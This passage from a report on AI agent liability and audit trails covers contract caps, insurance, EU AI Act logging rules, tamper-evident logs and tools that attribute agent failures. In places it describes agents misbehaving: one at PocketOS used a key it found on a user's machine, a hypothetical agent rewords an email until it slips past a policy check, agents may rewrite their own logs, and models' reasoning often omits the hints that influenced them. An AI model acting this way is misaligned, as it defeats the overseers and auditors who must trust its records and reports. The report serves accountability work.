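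The court has allowed the applicants to sue Workday as an agent of the employers. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the ruling covers what Workday's own AI does but not screening by criteria an employer chose. A similar division would suit the email case. The builder would answer for how the agent selects what to put in a message, and the deployer for which records it could read. But the discrimination laws in *Mobley* expressly extend to employers' agents, so a court in a data leak case would need another basis for holding the builder liable.

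The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants. Strydom reports that the data belongs to the employers and sits in separate accounts that Workday is not free to access. Someone who sues a vendor may therefore have to seek the evidence from each of the vendor's customers separately.

### Contracts and insurance

Companies usually agree in advance how to share losses. A liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other company's losses from certain events, such as a customer's lawsuit. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists both among the factors that would determine what a company owes if an intruder used its agent to attack others.

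A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. The product directive prohibits contracts that limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person, and a deployer's contract with its vendor cannot reduce a customer's rights under the GDPR. But a cap can stop the deployer from recovering money from the vendor. The GDPR has no rule on whether a contract may limit this recovery, so the answer may depend on national contract law, under which courts often refuse to enforce caps after deliberate or grossly negligent breaches.

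Builders have a reasonable case for capping their liability. A builder charging modest fees cannot promise to cover every record its deployers might expose, and only the deployers know how many records that is. But a low cap gives the builder less reason to fix faults that only it can see. It also makes the builder's share of liability depend largely on bargaining power, whereas Reed and colleagues would tie that share to knowledge and control.

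Insurance may cover losses the deployer can't recover, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI in some management and professional liability policies. But in 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies that cover losses from AI errors.

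For a leak, the deployer's cyber policy probably matters more, because general liability policies often already exclude data breaches. The deployer should check whether the cyber policy covers disclosures by its own software or only attacks by outsiders, since the email involved no attacker.

### A hypothetical leak costing €2 million

In an invented example, an agent in the EU discloses the records of 20,000 customers and a court awards each of them €100, so the deployer owes €2 million. The vendor hosting the agent is also liable and bears 60% of the responsibility, but its contract caps what it owes the deployer at €100,000.

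| Situation | Vendor bears | Insurer bears | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers sue the deployer; no cap | €1.2 million | – | €0.8 million |
| Customers sue the deployer; the cap applies | €0.1 million | – | €1.9 million |
| As above, with insurance that pays €1 million | €0.1 million | €1 million | €0.9 million |
| Customers sue the vendor; the cap applies | €1.2 million | – | €0.8 million |

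Under the cap, the vendor pays 5% of the bill for a leak that was mostly its responsibility. If the deployer's insurance excludes AI, the deployer pays €1.9 million itself.

The last row differs because the vendor owes the customers the full €2 million, whatever its contract with the deployer says. The vendor pays them and recovers the deployer's 40% share. A careful vendor would require the deployer to indemnify it for customers' claims above the cap, which would return the deployer's loss to €1.9 million.

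Compensation is only part of what a leak costs. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite an IBM study of 602 organisations that put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million in 2026. Such estimates include expenses like investigation and lost business, which the deployer may also be unable to pass on.

The customers receive €100 each in every row, but only if someone liable can pay. If the deployer went bankrupt with €500,000 left for them, they could claim the rest from the vendor, because it is liable for the entire damage. If the vendor had done nothing wrong, they would have no claim against it and would receive €25 each.

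## What a decision trail has to record

A decision trail is the record of what an agent did, with what data, under whose authority and after which approvals. A deployer that wants its vendor to bear 60% of the bill for a leak has to show what the vendor's software did. A regulator considering a fine needs to know whether the company limited and supervised its agent, and a court may need to know whether the agent departed from its instructions. Much of that evidence has to come from the decision trail. Most companies already keep logs, but engineers usually design them for finding faults, so they may not show whether anybody broke a rule.

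Nian and colleagues claim that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". They call a system auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to determine whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. The claim is slightly too strong. Under the GDPR, a controller has to prove that its security was adequate, so a regulator can hold a company to account because the company has no records. But without records, nobody would learn what had happened to the data, and the company could not show that its vendor was at fault.

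### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues work backwards from what an auditor must be able to conclude. They argue that a defensible verdict has five parts, each depending on a different quality of the record.

| Part of the verdict | Quality the record needs | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear; share of the necessary details that survive for each |
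| Its context | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that appear; how much of the run is missing |
| A finding on compliance | Policy checkability | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay before it can reveal a violation |
| The responsible chain | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain; average length of the chain recovered |
| A guarantee that the record is intact | Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

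The relevant actions include tool calls, file changes, approvals and handovers to another agent, but not every calculation inside the model. Suppose the agent in the email case took five such actions and an auditor needs six details about each. A log that records only the tool's name and the time for each action covers all five actions but only two of the six details. It shows that the agent queried the customer table but not whose records came back.

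Phases are the stages of a run, including retries, approvals and handovers. Nian and colleagues say current tools rarely represent them. The researchers measure how much is missing as well as the share of phases covered, because a log that covers 90% of the phases might have missed one step or a thousand.

As formally defined, the measure of delay counts only the time until the record is sufficient to reveal a violation, even if nobody looks at it. WorkOS could therefore have scored well despite taking five days to notice the outsider's agent, because it had logs of the agent.

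The chain of responsibility runs from the component that acted back to the person who set the task. Suppose one agent hands part of its work to a second agent, which picks a third-party add-on that calls an outside service. An auditor who has only a log of that last call cannot trace it back to the person.

Nian and colleagues count a system as auditable when seven of the ten measures meet thresholds chosen for the deployment. They give no guidance on setting these thresholds, so customers learn little from a vendor's claim that its agent is "auditable" until the vendor discloses the thresholds it used.

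### A log that decides the email case

Suppose the company has a rule that no customer data leaves without approval. This is what Nian and colleagues call a structural policy, meaning that a program can check it mechanically from the record. An invented log of the agent's run might look like this:

| Time | Action | Customer data? | Outcome | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Read the customer table | Yes | The database returned records | Not needed |
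| 10:03 | Send draft A to an outside address | Yes | A policy check blocked it | None |
| 10:10 | Send draft B to the same address | Yes | The mail server sent it | Sales manager approved draft B at 10:09 |

The agent never sent draft A, and it sent draft B after the manager had approved it, so it complied with the rule. That may surprise the recipient, since the email still contained details that the company should have withheld. But the log records that the manager approved draft B, so the manager is the person to ask. The manager can explain why the draft looked acceptable, or report that the approval screen did not show the whole text.

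The approval entry has to identify the draft the manager approved. If it contained only the word "approved", an auditor could not tell whether the manager had seen draft A or draft B, or whether the agent had changed the text afterwards.

No column in this log could show whether the company should have withheld the details, because that depends on what the email meant and what the recipient already knew. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to structural policies and leave rules about meaning as an open problem. For those rules, the trail can at best preserve the text for a person to judge.

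Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) print a sample log from their own email agent in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*. It shows the agent writing an email, asking the person who started the task to approve it, receiving a request to change the event date and starting a new draft. An ordinary log might have kept only the final message. The sample illustrates what a log can contain but doesn't show how well such logs work in practice.

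### The same log without the approvals

Without the approval column, the log would still show that a check blocked draft A and that draft B went out seven minutes later. But an auditor could not tell from the remaining entries whether the manager approved draft B or the agent reworded the message until it passed the check, and so could not say whether the company's rule was followed.

Nian and colleagues state this as a general result, their Proposition 1. Every structural policy needs certain fields. Here they are whether the message contained customer data, whether it went outside the company, and whether somebody approved it first. Write F(π) for the fields that policy π needs, and F(s₁), F(s₂) and so on for the fields that the log preserves about each relevant step. The log can decide the policy only if

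F(π) ⊆ F(s₁) ∪ F(s₂) ∪ … ∪ F(sₙ)

Together, the steps in a decision trail must supply every field the policy needs. If a field is missing from all of them, the result is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". Logging more events doesn't help if they also lack that field, such as the approval field.

The proposition follows almost immediately from the definitions, and Nian and colleagues admit that it is "not a deep result". It still matters in practice because someone, often an engineer who has never read the company's data policy, has to choose the fields before the agent starts work, and no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace.

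The fields an auditor needs can vary from case to case. If draft B had contained no customer data, for example, it would have complied with or without approval. If the company found the manager's approval in an email inbox, that would settle the matter, but the auditor would be relying on a second record, which may be easier to alter than the first.

Empty fields also cause trouble, because a blank under "approval" could mean that nobody approved the message or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. Writing "none" instead of leaving a blank is an easy first step.

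OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a voluntary AI security standard. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the standard requires logs of security-critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision.

### Why an agent needs an identity of its own

If the agent logs in with the employee's account, the mail server records that the employee sent the email. Nobody can tell from that record whether she wrote it, approved it or didn't know about it. She could easily take the blame for a wider failure.

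If six agents use the same key to read the customer table, the database can record which key was used but not which agent used it, so the company can't trace the request to the person who set the task. The company also can't block one agent without blocking the other five.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1 in large organisations. That figure includes all kinds of keys and automated accounts, so it doesn't show how many AI agents there are. They argue that organisations have spent three decades learning to manage staff accounts but have not applied the same discipline to machine accounts. They also describe each handover between agents as a potential accountability gap, because agents pass instructions and credentials along chains without clearly assigned responsibility.

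A better arrangement gives each agent its own identity and a credential that names the person it is acting for. In the email case, the credential could show that agent 14 is working for a particular employee, on one customer's query, until 11:00. Every log entry would then identify both the agent that acted and the person who authorised it. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe "just-in-time" access, which a system grants for one task and withdraws when the task ends. They also describe a model that records every handover between agents as a separate, verifiable relationship.

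Nian and colleagues point out that proposals for signed delegation tokens cover the moment of authorisation but not the rest of the run. Such a token proves what the agent had permission to do, but it doesn't record what the agent did.

Different companies may also hold different parts of the trail. The deployer logs the request, the builder logs the agent's steps, and the database host logs the query. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that someone must match these records across agents, clocks and organisations to establish who authorised an action, on what basis and for what purpose. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that when several agents share a decision, no single log captures all of it. Attaching a common task number to every call would make the records much easier to match, but each company would have to agree to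 store the number and pass it on. A deployer has the most power to insist on this before it signs the contract.

### Showing that nobody altered the record

A company facing a large claim has a motive to alter its logs, and an agent with wide permissions may be able to alter them too. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) counts any record as self-report if an agent can rewrite it afterwards, however detailed it is. Such a record is little better as evidence than the written confession that PocketOS's founder obtained from his coding agent.

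Nian and colleagues grade protection on four levels. The top two use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text. Changing a single character of the text changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct another text with the same hash.

| Level | How it works | What it proves to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Anyone with access can edit the log | Nothing beyond the company's word |
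| 1: append-only | The system adds entries and prevents anyone from deleting or reordering old ones | That the sequence is complete, if the outsider trusts the system that enforces the rule |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains the hash of the one before | That nobody changed an entry without also recalculating every later hash |
| 3: signed | A secret key signs entries or batches of them | That the key's holder signed these entries and nobody has changed them since |

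The higher levels do not automatically include the protections of the lower ones. In a short test of a signed, hash-chained log, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) found that the system caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, time or tool, but not the removal of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Someone who wanted to hide the email could therefore cut the log off just before 10:10.

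A person with full control of the database can also rebuild the whole chain with false entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes another hash-chained log, proposes that the operator regularly copy the latest hash to a place where nobody can alter it, such as write-once storage or a public register. A rebuilt chain will not match the copy. If the copy includes the latest entry's number, it also exposes a shortened log, unless the only entries removed were added since the last copy.

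Whether a signature on a log can be trusted depends on how the signing key is managed. A deployer that holds its own key can sign a false log, so a customer suing the deployer has reason to prefer a log signed by an independent service. Nian and colleagues add that signing an old log does not show whether it was changed before it was signed.

None of the four levels shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything. If the agent sent the email through a service that the log does not cover, the company's record will be intact but will not include the email.

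Some financial firms already face similar demands. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that American broker-dealers with electronic records must use write-once storage or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate an altered original. But those rules cover the firm's books, and it is unsettled whether an agent's instructions, retrieved documents and changes to its memory count as records that a firm must keep.

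### Testing whether such a trail is practical

Nian and colleagues present three sets of results, all from tools they built themselves, to show that trails are often inadequate and that better ones are feasible.

Their scanner, Agent Audit, examined the code of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The scan did not measure record-keeping, but Nian and colleagues reason that a project with poor basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

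The six projects may have far fewer than 617 real flaws. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and automatically classified 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions.

Aegis, the second tool, sits between an agent and its other programs. It examines each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. In the researchers' tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks they had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

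Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this, because a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports that its own checks take even less time, about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call, but this was measured on a single laptop and not under heavy load.

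So a company can hardly argue that proper logging would make its agent too slow. The larger burden is probably people's time, because at Aegis's error rate, an agent that made 10,000 harmless calls a day would generate about 120 false alarms for someone to deal with. The tool's own builders also chose the 48 attacks used to test it, so the results are little guide to how it would perform against an intruder who had studied it.

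The third experiment tested what an auditor can recover once the logs are gone. An agent's output is easily separated from the record of where it came from, for example when someone pastes it into an email. The method plants a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words as it writes. An auditor with the right key can later use the pattern to work out which agent wrote which passage.

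Nian and colleagues tried this with groups of four to six agents arranged in chains, stars and trees. The method attributed about 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent. When they removed every agent identifier, the score fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while the alternatives scored 0% to 4.2%. If the score is simply the percentage of correct attributions, guessing among four to six agents would do about as well, but the alternatives' very low scores suggest a stricter measure.

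At best, the method could show only which agent wrote the email's final paragraph, not whether the manager approved the email. It works only if somebody planted the pattern beforehand, and Nian and colleagues say it is no substitute for good logging.

They also acknowledge that they have not audited a deployed system from beginning to end. Their evidence comes entirely from open-source projects, and the commercial products that most companies buy could be better or worse.

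### The trail as a second copy of the data

To know exactly what the email revealed, an auditor needs its text and perhaps the records it drew on. A log that keeps both holds a second copy of the customer's data. It may also contain passwords and access keys that the agent used. An intruder who got into the log would find information from many systems in one place, much as the outsider's agent did in WorkOS's internal tool.

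*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a three-day workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed the risks of agents, describes this conflict as a paradox. A hospital has to be able to audit a medical agent that could make a catastrophic error, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. Logs that identify users can also become a form of surveillance, and someone with access may use them for another purpose.

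The workshop's proposed remedies include layered trails, access based on role, selective disclosure, and different storage periods for routine data and evidence. Jenkins and colleagues sensibly suggest judging any such design by whether developers, deployers, regulators, courts and affected users can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing personal information irrelevant to them. The remedies are directions for research, and the workshop did not test them.

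Proposition 1 shows which fields a company needs to record for each rule. For the approval rule, the log has to show that draft B contained customer data, but not which data. A company could keep this record for years and store the full text separately, encrypted, for a much shorter time.

The slim record is reliable only if its labels are correct. IMDA warns that an agent may not recognise data as sensitive. If the software mistakenly marks draft B as free of customer data, the log will wrongly show that no approval was necessary, and only the text could reveal the error. The company would catch some of these mistakes if it regularly checked a sample of messages before deleting them.

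*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete the content without breaking the chain of hashes. Each row holds the encrypted content and a separate hash of it. When the storage period ends, the system wipes the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still verifies because it was calculated from the hashes. A short item such as a phone number needs extra protection, since anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

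After deleting the message text, the company can still prove that the manager approved a message at 10:09 and that it went out at 10:10. But a customer who discovers the leak a year later can't use the log to prove what the message contained. Companies should at least suspend deletion once somebody reports an incident, though this doesn't help people who discover a leak after the text is gone. Keeping the text longer would help a few customers prove their claims, but it would reduce the privacy of every customer in the log.

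### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that writes to customers would usually fall outside both categories. In that case, its builder has no logging duty under the Act, but the deployer must still be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR.

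| Provision | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider (the system's developer) | Design the system so that it can record events automatically over its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

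The European Commission's *Article 26* allows other laws, especially on data protection, to change the six-month minimum for deployers' logs. Six months is enough for an incident that somebody notices quickly, but a customer may not learn of a leak until after that.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. By October the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management. The draft standard on logging was open for public comment until 20 August,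 according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

The standard matters because Article 12 leaves the content of a log largely open. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and that list includes the people who checked the results. For other high-risk systems, it does not expressly require the name of whoever approved an action, so a log might comply and still not settle a question about approval.

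The Act separately requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty but fail to support this oversight. If so, a provider would be wise to record approvals anyway. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes regulators as converging on trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 explicitly requires only that trails be automatic.

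The high-risk rules also exempt systems already on the market before the relevant start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that buys an agent in November 2027 to rank job applicants could therefore use it for years without these logging duties. However, agents often receive new models and tools, and the employer and the regulator may disagree about which update was significant.

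## Reviewing a decision trail and dividing responsibility

Even a complete decision trail needs somebody to interpret it. The reviewer has to get from a list of actions to a finding about who should answer for the harm, which takes four steps:

1. Fix the harmful outcome.
2. Trace back the actions that led to it.
3. Ask which of those actions made a difference.
4. Ask which of them broke a duty.

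In the email case, the reviewer can start from the outcome "a customer's private details reached an outside address at 10:10". "The agent sent an email" would be too vague, because sending emails was the agent's job. From that message, the trail leads back to the manager's approval, the text of draft B, the agent's search of the customer table and the employee's request. The company's decision to give the agent the whole table came earlier still and is probably in a different record. Draft A is not on this path, because a policy check blocked it, but it shows that the company's software had already stopped one message to the same address.

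The reviewer then asks whether the leak would still have happened without each action. It would not have happened if the manager had refused. Nor would it have happened without the employee's request, but few people would blame an employee for asking. Their duties were different, since the manager was supposed to read the draft before approving it, while the employee was doing ordinary work.

When several agents work together, the reviewer also has to find out where an error began. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a program that correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A later agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. In a data leak, one agent might label a confidential file as public and another might send it, relying on that label.

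BLADE is an automatic reviewer that checks handovers between agents for whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error. These checks improved its accuracy at finding the crucial step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Simply mapping which steps depended on which gave mixed results.

### How well software finds the cause

Reviewing trails by hand is slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs in which teams of AI agents failed to answer real-world questions. Three experts labelled each log with the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The work took them 84 hours in total, nearly half an hour per log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

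The collection, called Who&When, became a common test for automatic reviewers. The first results were poor. With GPT-4o, the best method for naming the agent read the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the step read the log one step at a time and was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, accuracy at naming the step fell almost to zero.

Those scores are now out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) identified the agent at fault in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. It maps how each step used earlier ones, then traces suspected errors forwards and backwards through the map. A month later, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reported 69.6% and 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was also given the correct answers to the tasks.

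Mistakes are still hard to locate in longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects logs of 1,140 failed runs in which the decisive mistake typically came 48 steps before the end. The paper's own method identified the exact step in 24.1% of the logs, and CoLFA did about as well. In its better run, CoLFA came within five steps of the mistake in 36% of the logs. That would sometimes save a human reviewer a lot of reading, but nearly two times in three it would send the reviewer to the wrong part of the trail.

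Some much higher scores call for more caution. In *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trained reviewer found the right step in 91.4% of test logs from Who&When Pro, a newer collection in which researchers deliberately insert an error at a known step. On the original Who&When, where the errors arose naturally, the reviewer found the right step in 45.4% of one group of logs and 33.3% of the other.

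In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) offer a likely explanation for part of that gap. They built a simple classifier that scored the words of each step without seeing any other step. It found the inserted error in 95% to 100% of runs from the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning. A reviewer could therefore score high on those logs without checking any step against the rest of the run.

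These tests also start from a task that failed, whereas the agent in the email case succeeded in sending its email. Their goal is to identify one faulty software agent, but a leak may have several causes, including a check that nobody carried out. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent with a supervising role stayed silent through the decisive error but was not labelled as the agent at fault.

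A more basic weakness of reading a log is that it cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They want reviewers to restart the agent from a saved point, change only the suspected cause and see what happens.

### How Audita grades responsibility

Du and Chen's system, Audita, combines such reruns with a formula for degrees of responsibility. They designed it for fleets of AI-controlled machines, such as warehouse robots, but the method applies to any harmful outcome that a program can detect in the record.

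Every message between the parties includes its author's name, its content, citations of the earlier messages it responds to, the change its author intends and a signature. By citing an earlier message, the author admits to acting because of it, so the reviewer doesn't have to infer the connection from timing.

Audita then checks whether each command had its intended effect and whether that effect contributed to the harm. It drops any command that fails this test, however alarming the wording. For those that remain, it calculates

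ρ = 1 / (|X\*| + |W\*|)

ρ is the degree of responsibility, from 0 to 1, and the vertical bars mean "the number of items in". X\* is the cause, a set of acts with no unnecessary members whose removal would have prevented the harm. W\* is the witness set, the other facts that the reviewer must hold as they were to identify the cause. If an agent took part in several causes, it gets the highest of the scores.

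An example with a backup agent shows how the witness set works. Suppose one agent sends a confidential file, and a second agent would have sent it if the first had not. Removing the first agent's message would not prevent the leak, because the second agent would send the file instead. But removing it does prevent the leak if the reviewer holds fixed the fact that the second agent sent nothing. That fact is the only item in the witness set, and the first agent's message is the only item in the cause, so the first agent scores 1/(1 + 1), or one half. In the kinds of incident that Du and Chen tested, the witness set is always empty, so the score is 1 divided by the size of the cause.

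Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the incident without it. If the harm still occurs, Audita discards the finding.

### A leaked file with four agents

Suppose a company's sales agent and billing agent each send the same confidential file to an outside address. A support agent also tries, but a filter on its account blocks the message. The company requires a checking agent to inspect every attachment before it is sent. The checking agent doesn't inspect any of them, although an inspection would have stopped both copies.

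| Agent | What happened | Score | Did it break a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Sent the file | 1/2 | Yes, its instructions prohibited sending files to outsiders |
| Billing | Sent the same file | 1/2 | No, its instructions listed the address as approved |
| Support | Tried to send the file, but a filter blocked it | 0 | Yes, its instructions prohibited sending files to outsiders |
| Checking | Never made the required inspection | 1 | Yes, it omitted the inspection |

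Removing only the sales agent's message would not prevent the leak, because the billing agent's copy would still get out. Preventing it requires removing both messages, so the two together are the cause, and each sender gets a responsibility score of one half. The support agent scores zero because its message never reached anyone.

Audita treats the missing inspection as a separate item, even though no message exists for it. If the checking agent had done the inspection, neither copy would have leaked, so the omission alone is a complete cause and scores one. If the rule had covered only the sales agent's mail, the omission would have scored one half, because the billing agent's copy would have leaked anyway.

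#### Why the scores are not shares of blame

The four scores add up to two. If one mail server had relayed both copies and signed its own messages, it would also score one, because neither copy would have left without it. Audita marks such a party as a "conduit" if it only passed on what it received.

A court dividing a €2 million bill therefore could not use the scores as percentages. It could scale them to add up to 100%, but then the owner of the checking agent would pay twice as much as the owner of the sales agent. The formula doesn't justify that split, because it measures how many things would have had to go differently to prevent the leak and doesn't account for how careless anyone was or who could best afford the loss.

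#### Why breach needs a separate judgement

Audita follows the structure of negligence law, with separate findings on duty, breach, causation and harm. It counts an agent as culpable only if the agent broke a duty and helped cause the outcome. In the example, the sales agent and the checking agent meet both conditions. The billing agent was involved but followed its instructions, so the reviewer should ask who approved the address. The support agent broke a duty but didn't cause the leak, and its owner still needs to fix the agent.

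Keeping the findings separate also protects an innocent party from being framed. A dishonest insider could program an agent to leak a file only after receiving a routine message from a colleague's agent, and to cite that message as the reason. The colleague's agent would then be a real cause of the leak. Du and Chen simulated 600 such attacks, of two kinds. Every attack raised the innocent agent's score to one, but Audita never classified it as culpable, because it had broken no duty.

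The verdict depends heavily on which duties the reviewer applies. When Du and Chen changed the standard but not the facts, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. A company that gives its agents very few duties could make them hard to fault, so a reviewer should compare those duties with the law and with what the company promised its customers. The reviewer also has to identify the organisation or person behind each agent, since software cannot pay compensation.

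### What Audita's results show

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. One agent planned the work, three attempted the problem, another combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers inserted faults and compared each method's scores with the correct ones. The total difference, which they call responsibility error, averaged 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. Audita's error was 0.159, even without the answers to the problems.

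In 138 of the 145 harmful incidents, a solver and the agent combining the answers were jointly responsible, so any method that named only one culprit would lose points. The correct scores also came from the theory of responsibility that Audita uses. The comparison therefore shows that Audita applies the theory well, but someone who rejects the theory has less reason to value that result. Another method that assigns degrees of responsibility, based on Shapley values from game theory, came closer, with an error of 0.223, and it beat Audita on the weakest of three models.

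The second test used more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents, modelled on patterns in 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors in its main tests. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed nobody, whereas language models named a culprit every time, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. This matters for data leaks too, because a company under pressure may be glad to have anyone to blame.

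Audita loses its advantage when it can only read logs. On the Who&When dataset, where runs can't be restarted, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time. The same language model scored between 41.3% and 51.1% using the usual methods of reading the logs.

#### Three assumptions

Audita's guarantees depend on three conditions:

- The reviewer can rerun the system exactly, with the same model, settings and surroundings.
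- The parties influence each other only through recorded messages.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

Many companies would struggle to meet all three. Agents that share a database or a memory file can influence each other without sending a message. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not assign any to additional parties. A stolen key is worse, because the record would then appear to identify the wrong party conclusively. This is a realistic risk, since the agent at PocketOS used a key it had found on a user's machine.

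Exact reruns are probably the hardest condition to meet, because most deployers use a model on its developer's servers, where the same input may not produce the same output twice. In that case, Audita has to repeat the rerun many times and report how much removing an act reduced the chance of harm, and how closely the reruns followed the original actions. The result could still be useful in a civil court, which usually decides what was more likely than not, but it no longer proves that the actual harm would not have happened without the act.

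Even without an AI model, restarting from a saved state can go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. At a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and at 20%, 20 did. The restored copies always matched each other, so a reviewer who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. The saved states didn't include the random number generator's position. Once the researchers restored that too, every run matched the original.

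#### From machines to data

Du and Chen have not tested Audita on real robots or commercial systems, and none of their tests involved a leak. Audita works only with duties that a program can check. A program can easily measure a robot's position and compare it with a safety limit, but checking whether a sentence in an email is confidential is harder because that depends on the sentence's meaning. Audita also requires harm to occur at a definite moment, so it does not cover an agent that builds an intrusive profile of somebody over months.

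A reviewer who reruns the task that caused a leak needs an isolated copy of the mail system, or the agent could send the file again. The agent also needs the customer records it had the first time, which the company may since have corrected or deleted. Keeping a full copy of every record in case of a rerun would be hard to reconcile with data protection law.

### The agent's own explanation

The reasoning an agent records during a run is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it gives afterwards, though asking for an explanation is easier than rerunning the agent. The governance practitioners whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed valued records of an agent's reasoning steps, often more than ordinary logs, and described them as a "gold-mine" for finding faults. The agent at PocketOS confessed after the deletion, in answer to an angry customer's question, and could have composed much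 of its confession by reading back over the conversation.

Recorded reasoning can help a reviewer. Xu and Gao asked three language models to find the faulty step in 311 runs of an agent playing a text game. The models were right 56% to 59% of the time when the log included the agent's reasoning, and their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points without it. But the researchers who made these logs had inserted each error through an instruction to the agent, and the reasoning at that step often revealed it. A real agent that misjudges what is confidential may write sensible reasoning because it has not detected a problem.

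A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

An account can also mislead without containing anything false. In the email case, an agent that reported only "I sent the email after the manager approved it" would be telling the truth but leaving out the blocked draft, which a reviewer most needs to know about.

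Agents are also imperfect critics of their own work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when the same claim appeared to come from their own earlier thinking.

A reviewer should treat the agent's account as a lead to check against the log. If the agent writes that it checked the recipient's clearance, the log should contain a request to the system that holds clearances. If there is no such request, the claim is probably false. No log entry can confirm a motive, such as wanting to save the customer time, so the finding should not depend on one.

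### Who should do the review

The people best placed to review a trail often have an interest in the result.

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
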